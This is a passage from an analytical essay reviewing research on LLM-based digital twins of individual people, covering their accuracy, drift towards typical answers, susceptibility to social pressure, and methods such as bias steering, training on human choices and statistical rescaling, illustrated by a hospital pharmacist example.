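The more accurate twins contain no information about how individuals differ from one another, so a hospital could not use them to find out which of its pharmacists was the most careful.

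How well a twin matches a person also depends on what researchers correlate. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six models on Twin-2K-500. Correlations between one person's answers and the twin's across many questions were moderate to high, but correlations across people on a single question were mostly below .30. A twin can do well on the first measure just by giving high answers to the questions that nearly everybody answers with a high number.

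Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but these did not do much better. The best correlation with any version was .232. The German twins did far better, with a best accuracy of 78.8 percent and a best correlation of .59. But most of the German questions were about work, housing, migration, income and family, and fewer than 4 percent were about attitudes or personality. A model can often infer one fact about a household from others, but this is little evidence that it can predict how someone would react to an insistent doctor.

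### Drift towards a typical person

Many twins answer more like the generic model, which is the same model given no information about anyone, than like the person they imitate. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the answers of fully informed twins differed by an average of 25 percent of the scale from those of the people they imitated, 17.5 percent from those of the generic model, and 13 percent from those of twins given only demographic information. For 154 of the 164 outcomes, answers varied less among the twins than among the people.

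Peng and colleagues call this insufficient individuation and describe four other distortions. The twins relied on demographic stereotypes. They were less accurate for people with less education or income, and for people with strong political views. They leaned more than the people they imitated towards certain opinions, such as trusting other people and accepting algorithms in hiring. They also reasoned too well, which Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality.

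Di Cursi and colleagues show that a model's average error can be low even when its answers drift. GPT-4 read people's posts and answered a personality questionnaire as if it were them. Its average error for openness to experience was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large population. But the error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people and about 0.2 for the most open quarter. The median person in the study scored 4.25, so a model that rated everyone as open would have a low average error. When GPT-4 had no posts to read, its error was still only 0.58.

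GPT-4 did better when Di Cursi and colleagues gave it the person's trait scores directly, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. So for at least some traits, it could imitate an unusual person but could not recognise one from their posts.

Some drift toward the average is reasonable, since even an ideal predictor predicts closer to the average when it has less information. In every task, Zhang and Ma's twins tended to rate low-scoring people too high and high-scoring people too low, as an ideal predictor would. More information should reduce the drift, and in Park and colleagues' study it did. Twins given only demographics matched the generic model on 75 percent of answers and the person they modeled on 61 percent. Twins given the interview and survey answers matched the generic model on 64 percent and the person on 73 percent.

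The German twins are partly a counterexample. Averaged over all versions, the spread of their answers was 99 percent of the human spread for Qwen 3, 88 percent for Gemma 4 and 107 percent for Ministral 3. But a realistic spread does not mean that each twin differs from the others in the right way. Even when the models were given only demographic facts, the average spread was 98 percent of the human one, although the correlations were between .25 and .36.

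If drift affects reactions as well as opinions, twins would overstate the reactions of people who are hard to move and understate those of people who are easily moved. Suppose that pressure makes a typical pharmacist approve three more of every ten borderline prescriptions, a firm one no more than before, and a timid one six more. Twins that drift halfway to the typical reaction would approve 1.5 more for the firm pharmacist and 4.5 more for the timid one. The average change would still be correct, at three. But the hospital chose its pharmacist because she is unusually careful, so under pressure her twin would approve prescriptions that she would refuse, which is the more dangerous error.

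### Average effects in experiments with twins

Each of Park and colleagues' five experiments changed one feature of a situation, such as whether a person who caused harm seemed to intend it. The order of the five effects by size was almost the same for the twins (language models imitating individual people) as for humans, with a correlation of .92, but the twins' effects were larger. When the twins were given only demographics, their standardised effects were typically 8.2 times the human ones. Giving them the interview and survey answers reduced this to 4.9 times.

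Part of that excess arises because the twins' answers vary less than people's answers do. On the General Social Survey, they had 87 percent of the human spread. If that ratio also held in the experiments, the twins' typical effect would still be more than four times the human effect in raw units. The ratio may not hold, because an interview can reveal why two people differ on religion without revealing why they would blame a stranger differently. Five experiments are a small sample, but they suggest that a frontier model with a great deal of information about each person can still exaggerate average effects.

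Zhang and Ma found the opposite in experiments on biases. They tested whether digital twins reproduced 16 effects that had appeared in the Twin-2K-500 participants. Gemma 4 31B reproduced only 5, and the best model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11.

In one experiment, people saw a high or low number before estimating how many African countries there are. The number hardly affected the twins, and several models gave the correct answer, 54, in more than 90 percent of cases. In another experiment, about 45 percent of people typically refuse a vaccine because it carries a small risk of its own, but fewer than 10 percent of twins refused it in the five models for which Zhang and Ma give a rate. In a test of whether people continue with something because they have already paid for it, the effect went in the wrong direction in five of the six models.

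A large effect can also be a sign of good reasoning. People who read a description of a man should think he is more likely to be an engineer if he comes from a group with 70 engineers than from one with 30, but they tend to neglect those numbers. Several of Zhang and Ma's models often gave the stated proportion as their answer. This may be why the proportions affected Wang and colleagues' twins so much more than they affected people. If so, the larger effect means that the twins were less prone to this bias than people were.

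The result also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues' twins, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, responded to the framing of a choice slightly more than people did. None of the three DeepSeek models that Zhang and Ma tested showed a framing effect, although both studies used the Twin-2K-500 participants. In Peng and colleagues' studies, twins strongly favoured the default option in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic one.

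Twins may also react to things that a researcher never meant to change. Zhang and Ma describe an argument by George Gui and Olivier Toubia that changing one detail of a prompt can lead a model to infer that other details have changed too. If a prompt mentions a long queue, the model might infer that the hospital is badly run and its doctors are careless, and make the simulated pharmacist stricter. The real pharmacist knows her hospital and would not draw that conclusion from a long queue.

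### When other people disagree

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how far a person and a model of that person move under the same social influence. In an earlier study, people rated how much they believed a political statement, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). They saw what several other participants thought and could change their rating, then chose whose opinions to see in later rounds.

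Proma and colleagues studied 341 of these people, each of whom had completed three rounds on immigration or on oil and fuel. They gave each person's twin the same statements and peers' opinions, using 12 open models from 2024 and 2025. The prompt included the person's demographics and scores on a very short personality test. In the second stage, it also included the twin's first rating and its stated reason.

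The study measures social influence as

correlation of (peers' average − first rating) with (second rating − first rating).

A score of 1 means those furthest from their peers always moved furthest towards them, and 0 means the changes were unrelated to the peers. People scored about .32.

| Model | Twins' social influence score | Difference from people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | .55 | Higher |
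| gpt-oss-20B | .53 | Higher |
| Llama 3 8B | .50 | Higher |
| Qwen3 1.7B | .50 | Higher |
| Gemma 3 4B | .49 | Higher |
| Llama 3 70B | .49 | Higher |
| Qwen3 32B | .45 | Higher |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .44 | Higher |
| gpt-oss-120B | .38 | Could be chance |
| Qwen3 8B | .38 | Could be chance |
| Gemma 3 27B | .34 | Could be chance |
| Qwen3 4B | −.02 | Lower |

Eleven of the 12 models scored above people, and eight did so by more than chance would explain. The twins also changed their ratings more on average than people did. The larger model was closer to people in the Gemma and gpt-oss families, but there was no such pattern in the Qwen3 family.

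However, the score measures how regularly the changes follow the gap, not how large they are, so it is not an amplification ratio. If the scale allowed fractions, someone who always moved a tenth of the way towards the peers would score 1, while someone who moved the whole way half the time, at random, and otherwise stayed put would score less despite moving five times as far on average.

Inconsistent answers can also raise the score. The first rating appears on both sides of the correlation, so when it happens to be too low, the peers lie above it and the next rating is likely to be higher as well. For someone who picked both ratings at random and ignored the peers, the score would be

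1 / √(2(1 + v)),

where v is the variance of the peers' averages divided by the variance of the ratings. That is between .50 and .71 for any v from 0 to 1. The twins saw their first rating, so they were not choosing at random, and the same effect raises people's scores. But Proma and colleagues set the models to produce unusually varied answers, and part of the difference could come from that. Having the twins rate each statement twice without showing them any peers would reveal how much.

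The twins' first ratings also differed from their peers' by a different amount than people's did. People's first ratings averaged about 2.25, while the twins' averages ranged from 0.86 to 3.10. Because the peers were real participants, some twins started more than a point away from them on average and had more room to move toward them. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and the reasoning models may have started low because they recognised this. A fairer test of susceptibility would give each twin its person's own first rating and reason before showing it the peers' opinions.

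The instructions also differed. People could change their rating, but the prompt asked the twin to consider its neighbours' opinions and explain its "update", which suggests that it should make one. The personas also left out the person's political opinions, and someone with no settled view has less reason to resist other people's opinions. The hospital's pharmacist has learned over years why she should refuse an unsafe dose. If her twin knows only her age, job and personality scores, two colleagues' signatures may persuade it more easily than they would persuade her.

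Even with these reservations, the result is evidence against the idea that twins are generally too rigid. But it does not show that a twin's beliefs change when its own person's do. Across all the models, the changes in twins' and people's beliefs were only weakly correlated.

People also influence their later situations by choosing whom to listen to. The twins chose much the same peers as the people they imitated. But in seven of the nine models that could do this task, the gap between a twin's belief and its chosen peers' beliefs was larger than the same gap for people, perhaps partly because the twins started with different beliefs. Over many rounds, people who choose peers who agree with them would face less pressure to change their beliefs than their twins would.

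### When the world changes

Zhang and Ma tested subtler circumstances with a survey that followed Americans through the Covid-19 pandemic. They told the twins the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events, and sometimes gave them a wrong date or invented events. For three of the four models, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point between these versions. For gpt-oss-120B, accuracy was somewhat lower when the date was in the past or the events were invented. The models usually recognised the dates and events, so they had not simply overlooked them.

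Zhang and Ma read this as limited sensitivity to time, but a twin's answers can change without becoming more or less accurate. If people's own answers hardly depended on the week, their twins' answers shouldn't depend on it much either. A more informative test would compare the change in each person's answers between two waves with the change in their twin's answers.

The date was also background information that the twin could ignore, whereas the belief study's prompt listed the peers' opinions and required a response to them. The same twin could easily overreact to explicit disagreement and underreact to a change in the world.

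### One person's if-then profile

None of these studies establishes that a twin has its person's if-then profile, because none repeatedly measures how the person and the twin each change from one kind of situation to another. *Identity from the Outside* calls Park and colleagues' results the strongest evidence that a model can match a particular person, but notes that the results concern questionnaires and tasks and that the study did not follow anyone over time.

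Existing data from the belief study would be enough to start. Each person completed three rounds, which Proma and colleagues treated as independent. They could instead test whether people who yield in one round tend to yield in the next, and whether their twins do too. Three rounds would give only a rough estimate for each person, but a strong pattern should be visible across 341 people.

The German panel could support a more ambitious test. Kinzinger and Hartmann used only the answers from 2023, but the survey has questioned many of the same people year after year, including before and after job losses, illnesses and divorces. Researchers could build a twin from a person's answers before such an event, tell it what happened, and compare the change in its answers with the change in the person's. They would have to check that the model had not seen the later answers. A life event also acts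 on a person much more slowly than an insistent doctor does.

The economic games suggest why if-then profiles may be hard to capture. Neither interviews nor surveys helped Park and colleagues' twins predict how people would play. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.27 with only demographics and 0.29 with all the data, while predicting the average choice for everyone had an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suspect that an interview reveals the values people express but not how those values combine with incentives. They cite research in which the chance to gain a good reputation increased generosity more among selfish people than among generous ones. Two people with different if-then profiles may therefore give the same amount when others are watching, though only one still gives when nobody is. People seldom describe themselves that way in an interview, so a twin built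 from what they say would probably miss the difference.

More relevant information does not reliably solve the problem. Wang and colleagues tried a study of what Democrats and Republicans think of each other, where a person's party should be especially informative. They also tried newer models and fuller descriptions of each person. Some measures improved, but not reliably enough to reduce the number of people researchers would need to survey.

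### Do people's own inconsistencies explain the gap?

Defenders of digital twins can reply that nobody should expect a twin to match all of a person's answers when the person answers inconsistently. If people change a fifth of their answers in two weeks, some of the twin's apparent errors are due to that inconsistency.

Inconsistency explains only part of the gap for opinions. On General Social Survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues' twins correlated with people at .64, and correcting for inconsistency in both the twins and the people raised this to .74. A perfect twin would reach 1 after this correction. The correction would help Peng and colleagues' twins even less. If their questions were about as noisy as those in Twin-2K-500, where people's answers correlated at about .61 between sessions, even a perfect twin would correlate with people at about √.61, or .78, far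 above the average of .20 for their twins.

People's retest consistency does not limit how accurate a twin can be either. Suppose someone answers yes on 80 percent of occasions and no on the rest. Her answers on two occasions agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent. A twin that always answered yes would match her 80 percent of the time, so it would predict her answers better than her own earlier answers do, but it would never vary as she does. A twin can therefore reach or exceed 100 percent of the human benchmark and still misrepresent how much her answers vary.

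Park and colleagues' twins seem to answer more consistently than people do. On questions with ordered answers, people's answers correlated at .76 with their own two weeks later. For the correction to raise .64 to .74, the twins' answers must have correlated at more than .95 between runs. This doesn't show that a twin of a hospital's pharmacist would be as steady under pressure as the pharmacist, because asking a twin the same question twice puts no pressure on it.

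The objection is much stronger for changes, because a measured change contains the noise of two answers. Proma and colleagues did not measure how consistently people respond to disagreement, so the weak correlation between twins' and people's belief changes could reflect inaccurate twins, inconsistent people or both. In the economic games, too, people's choices differed from their own earlier ones by an average of 0.21. Guessing the average gave an error of 0.28, so the twins had little room to do better.

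### More or less than the person?

Whether a group of twins reacts more or less strongly on average than the people they model depends on the circumstance. Twins overreact in some experiments where the changed detail is plain, including those that Park and colleagues ran on a 2026 model, and most models overreact to explicit disagreement from peers. Twins underreact in other cases, showing weaker forms of many biases that careful reasoning or good general knowledge would remove. A developer therefore cannot correct both errors by making the twin less sensitive to everything.

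Nobody can yet say whether a particular person's twin reacts more or less strongly than that person, and knowing the average error would not settle it. Twins that drift towards typical behaviour will tend to overstate the reactions of people who are hard to move and understate those of people who are easy to move. Because the correlations for single questions and for belief changes are low, it is unsafe to assume that a particular twin avoids this error, even if its questionnaire answers are very accurate.

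The belief study is the best evidence on resistance to pressure. It suggests that twins with thin personas give way to other people's opinions more readily than the people they imitate. However, it used small and medium-sized open models, giving way had trivial consequences, and its measure can count inconsistency as influence. None of these twin studies tested a person and their twin under orders from an authority or under time pressure. If the pharmacist's twin refused an unsafe dose while a senior doctor insisted, the hospital could check whether the refusal reflected the pharmacist herself by giving the same case to the twin of a colleague known to give way. If both twins refused, the first twin's refusal would not be evidence that it had captured her firmness.

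## Can an imitation's sensitivity be corrected?

Developers can change how strongly an imitation model responds to circumstances by adjusting it until it reaches a chosen score on a test of bias, training it on records of human choices, rewarding it for staying in character, or selecting which facts about a person it uses. They can also correct its predictions afterwards without changing the model. An imitation can get the size of the average effect wrong, miss one person's if-then profile, or react to irrelevant wording. A method that fixes one of these errors may leave the others in place or make them worse.

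### Choosing a level of bias

*CoBRA* presents software that measures a model's bias with adapted versions of classic experiments, then adjusts the model until the bias reaches the level a researcher has chosen. The software covers four biases, including deference to authority and following the majority, with two tests for each.

Every test question has five possible answers, worth from 4 points for the most biased to 0 for the least. If p₄ is the probability that the model gives the 4-point answer, and so on, then

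index = 4p₄ + 3p₃ + 2p₂ + p₁.

A model that gives the five answers probabilities of 40, 30, 20, 5 and 5 percent has an index of 2.95 on that question. To reduce the influence of wording and layout, the software averages the index over many versions of the question and shuffles the answers.

One of the two authority tests is named after Milgram but doesn't use his procedure. The model reads a claim from an authority, such as a geophysicist who maintains that the Earth is flat, and rates how far it agrees. Unlike in Milgram's experiment, nobody gives an order or appears to get hurt. The test also has no version without the authority, so the index measures how much the model agrees, not how much the authority changed its answer. A model that would call cryptocurrencies a scam anyway would score high on the question where an authority makes that claim, even if the authority had no effect on its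 answer.

The software can adjust the model in three ways. The simplest is to put a number in the prompt, telling the model to act with, say, 60 percent authority bias. Another is to change the model's internal activity while it runs. The researchers compare that activity under prompts that encourage the bias, discourage it or do neither, and extract a direction v that tracks the bias. They then add some amount of it, λ, to the model's internal state h:

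h′ = h + λv

Alternatively, they train one copy of the model to show the bias and another to resist it, then add part of the difference between the two copies to the original.

These settings worked fairly predictably in four small open models. Across all eight tests, the rank correlation between the strength of the adjustment and the resulting index averaged 0.94 for adding a direction and 0.86 for putting numbers in the prompt. Models given the same setting also answered more alike than unadjusted models did.

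One demonstration comes closer to measuring sensitivity to a situation. The researchers gave five versions of a model different tendencies to follow the majority, showed each version up to 15 gloomy social media posts, and had it write its own. Seeing the gloomy posts made the model's post gloomier, and this effect grew with the strength of the tendency. When the researchers described the tendency in words such as "little" or "much" instead, the versions barely differed. The researchers didn't compare any of these responses with people's.

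A researcher could use such a setting to correct an average effect, but would need human data to set the target. The setting also wouldn't capture differences between individuals. In a test of framing, ten different personas responded almost identically to the same setting. That makes the software predictable, but it means a digital twin's susceptibility would come from the number a developer chose rather than from the person being imitated. A single number for authority also can't represent a pharmacist who defers to the hospital's toxicologist but not to a hurried surgeon.

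### Training on people's choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with over 60,000 human participants and 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, learned to predict only the choices, not the instructions around them.

Centaur predicts each choice from everything the participant has done so far in the experiment. The table shows the published scores converted into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the participant's actual choice.

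| Test | Centaur | Llama, before this training | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | |

The preprint, *Centaur* (2024), reports that the model also did well on six other unfamiliar kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

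However, predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like that person from start to finish. Suppose someone plays the left of two slot machines for 55 rounds, then the right one for 45. A model that always predicts the last choice again will be wrong only once in 99 predictions, but it will never switch machines if it plays by itself.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in Centaur in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. They let it play alone and, after 50 rounds, swapped which machine usually paid out. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all. The original Llama model was worse at predicting individual choices but switched more convincingly. However, the benchmark was a simulated learner rather than a group of people.

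In another test, Namazova and colleagues used human data from the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have only one. They found that Centaur failed to reproduce this treatment effect. Binz and colleagues had let Centaur play the same task alone, and it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8. These results are compatible, because a model can match people's average score without responding to the circumstance that changes their behaviour.

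In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether the model uses its instructions. On the four tasks where Centaur predicted people best, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks, though less well than with the original instructions. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate answers.

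The test is somewhat unfair to Centaur, because the people it was predicting had never seen the false order, so ignoring it was the best way to predict them. But a developer would also use instructions to tell an imitation that circumstances have changed. If Centaur relied mainly on a pharmacist's last 20 decisions, it might miss the sentence about a senior doctor now insisting.

When Schröder and colleagues reworded moral scenarios to change their meaning, Centaur's ratings changed only slightly more than those of Llama 3.1 70B. Centaur's training on millions of human choices had therefore barely improved its response to a change in meaning.

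Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's developers had not answered its questions about the criticism before publication. Their strongest defence is still the model's success on unfamiliar experiments. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) offers some indirect support. It used AI agents to develop theories from experiments on Centaur, tested those theories on ten human experiments, and concluded that such theories can generalise to people. But a theory could generalise even if Centaur got the size of the effects wrong.

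This kind of training could correct average effects in tasks like those in the collection. But most of those tasks concern learning and decision-making, not obedience, and the data include little about who the participants were. Centaur can learn about an individual from her earlier choices in the same task, but those choices do not show how she would act under a different kind of pressure.

### Rewarding consistency

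In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues tried to stop personas drifting during long conversations by using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. They scored whether each line fitted the persona, whether it fitted the character's earlier lines, and whether the character's answers to questions about itself stayed the same. They report that training on these scores reduced inconsistency by more than 55 percent in models playing patients, students and chat partners.

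This training could reduce unwanted changes caused by the length or wording of a conversation. But none of the scores compares the model with a real individual, so the training can't distinguish a fault from a genuine reaction to circumstances. Suppose a persona describes the pharmacist as patient, although she snaps at colleagues when the queue is long. If her twin did the same, the scoring could count it as a contradiction, and training would remove that part of her if-then profile from the twin.

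A developer could avoid this by writing "patient, except when the queue is long" into the persona. Snapping would then be consistent with the persona, and training might make the twin snap more reliably. But the developer would already have to know how she reacts to a long queue.

### Learning which answers matter

In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) tried to learn when particular facts about a person matter. They used 40 questions from Twin-2K-500 about whether someone would buy a product at a given price. A language model proposed six traits that might affect the answers and found the relevant parts of each person's survey. The researchers kept a trait only if it improved predictions for a training group of 20 people and 20 products.

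Two traits remained, reluctance to spend and a taste for distinctive brands, based on only seven survey answers in total. The software also wrote a rule for when each trait should count. For example, reluctance to spend matters most for things people don't need, while a taste for distinctive brands matters only when the brand is relevant. This is a simple form of if-then profile. For one person who avoided mainstream brands, the rule correctly predicted that they wouldn't buy a supermarket's own chicken wings, whereas a twin with the full survey record predicted that they would.

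Deng and colleagues then tested 30 new people on 20 new products. With the rule and the selected answers, the accuracy of GPT-5.4-nano, a small 2026 model, rose from 57.3 to 62.3 percent in one survey session and from 55.8 to 62.6 percent in the other. People gave the same answer in both sessions 85.0 percent of the time.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from knowing the individual. Deng and colleagues also trained simple decision trees to predict people's answers from their two trait scores and the products' features. The best tree was 68.5 percent accurate, and still 65.2 percent accurate when given other people's trait scores, so the right person's scores added only 3.3 points. They don't report this swap for the language model, so part of its gain could come from better general rules about shopping.

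The method also did not transfer to experiments on cognitive biases, where none of nine candidate traits produced a detectable improvement. Those tests included at most 20 people, so they could have missed a small improvement. But the evidence for transfer covers only new people and products within the shopping task, and does not show that the method could predict how a pharmacist responds to an insistent doctor.

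### Rescaling with a small human sample

Researchers can also correct a model's predictions without changing the model. They measure an effect in both people and the model, calculate the amplification ratio A, and use it to rescale a new prediction:

corrected effect = model's effect / A

Suppose a long queue increases approvals of borderline prescriptions by 10 percentage points among pharmacists and 20 points among their twins, a ratio of 2. If an insistent doctor increases the twins' approvals by 40 points, dividing by 2 gives a corrected prediction of a 20-point increase among pharmacists.

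That is right only if the ratio for insistent doctors is also 2. If it is 0.8, the true human increase is 50 points, and the correction changes a prediction that was 10 points too low into one that is 30 points too low.

In practice, ratios can vary even more than this, as they do in Schröder and colleagues' moral scenarios. Across all 30 rewordings, GPT-4o-mini's ratings changed 0.19 times as much as people's. The table shows the effect of dividing the model's changes by that ratio for four of these rewordings.

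| Change in the scenario | Change in people's rating | Change in the model's rating | Amplification ratio | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a classmate's notes instead of exam answers | +0.97 | +1.43 | 1.5 | +7.5 |
| Taking a wounded fighter's hand instead of breaking it | +1.14 | +1.35 | 1.2 | +7.1 |
| Closing a lift door on a mosquito instead of a neighbour | +3.58 | +0.19 | 0.05 | +1.0 |
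| Paying debts before buying food for one's children instead of things for oneself | −2.88 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.6 |

The correction slightly improves the mosquito prediction but makes the other three worse. The predicted rating for copying a classmate's notes would be about 3.7, where 4 is extremely ethical, while people rated it −1.27.

Testing several known situations would at least reveal the problem. If five of them gave ratios of 1.2, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.8, a model's 40-point increase could correspond to a human increase of 14 to 33 points. Even that range assumes the new situation resembles the five old ones.

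A safer correction measures the model's error in the new situation itself. Suppose approvals rise by 40 points among 1,000 twins, by 25 points among a sample of 100 real pharmacists, and by 42 points among those 100 pharmacists' own twins. The twins overstate the effect in the sample by 17 points, and subtracting 17 from 40 gives a corrected estimate of 23 points for the whole group. This method doesn't require a constant ratio, but it does require observing 100 pharmacists under that pressure. Schröder and colleagues cite Harding and colleagues' objection that if researchers must check every simulation against human data, they could use the human data instead.

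Neither correction improves the individual profiles. If researchers divide every twin's change by 2, the twins that changed most still change most, and their correlation with the real people stays the same.

### Too steady or too pliable

Both consistency training and correction towards the average can therefore make a twin less like its person. For example, three pharmacists might each refuse nine of ten borderline prescriptions in calm conditions but differ in how they respond when a doctor insists. Twins trained for consistency would still refuse nine of ten, and twins corrected towards the average would all shift by the average human amount, so neither set would reproduce the differences between the pharmacists.

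| Refusals out of ten when a doctor insists | Real pharmacist | Twin trained to be steady | Twin trained to match the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm pharmacist | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Typical pharmacist | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Timid pharmacist | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The steady twins match only the firm pharmacist, and that match is a coincidence, because they would be just as steady if she weren't firm. The other twins have an amplification ratio of exactly 1 as a group, but the firm pharmacist's twin is as easily swayed as the crowd, and the one person this method gets right is also a coincidence.

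A hospital might reasonably prefer a steady imitation of its pharmacist, regardless of how she would respond herself. But the hospital would then be choosing a rule for its software, and her good judgement would no longer be a reason to trust the result.

### What data would the twin need?

To correct the twin's response to pressure, developers need to observe the person it imitates many times, both with and without that pressure. If a pharmacist refuses 90 percent of borderline prescriptions without pressure but 60 percent under it, developers would need about 29 cases in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 percent significance level. If a senior doctor insists on a borderline prescription once every two months, collecting the pressured cases would take almost five years. Each other kind of pressure would need its own cases.

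Data on her colleagues can help while there is little data on her. The best estimate then starts from the average change and moves towards her own:

estimate = average change + w × (her observed change − average change)

The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and increases with the amount of data on her. Suppose the average pharmacist's refusals fall by 30 points under pressure, and people's true changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. Suppose also that an estimate of her change from one calm case and one pressured case has a standard deviation of about 57 points. With five cases in each condition, w is about 0.38, so if her refusal rate didn't fall at all in those cases, the best estimate would still be a drop of about 19 points. With the same result from 30 cases in each condition, w would be about 0.78 and the estimated drop between 6 and 7 points. Matching the average pharmacist is therefore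 a sensible starting point, but estimating how far she differs requires data on her own behaviour under pressure.

Ordinary records may not provide that evidence even when the events have occurred. They may show that she approved a prescription, but not that a doctor had shouted at her or that the queue was long. Doctors may also insist most often when they have good clinical reasons. She would then approve more prescriptions under pressure because more of them were safe, and a twin trained on the records could wrongly learn to give way to insistence.

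A hospital could tell these explanations apart with staged exercises in which actors ask for equally risky prescriptions, insisting in some exercises and not in others. If the pharmacist knew about the exercise, she would know that no patient was in danger, but keeping it secret would mean deceiving her, putting her under stress and possibly distracting her from real patients. Milder pressure would be easier to justify, but using it to predict her response to an emergency would require the same unsupported assumption as rescaling, that her reaction to one situation shows how she would react to another.
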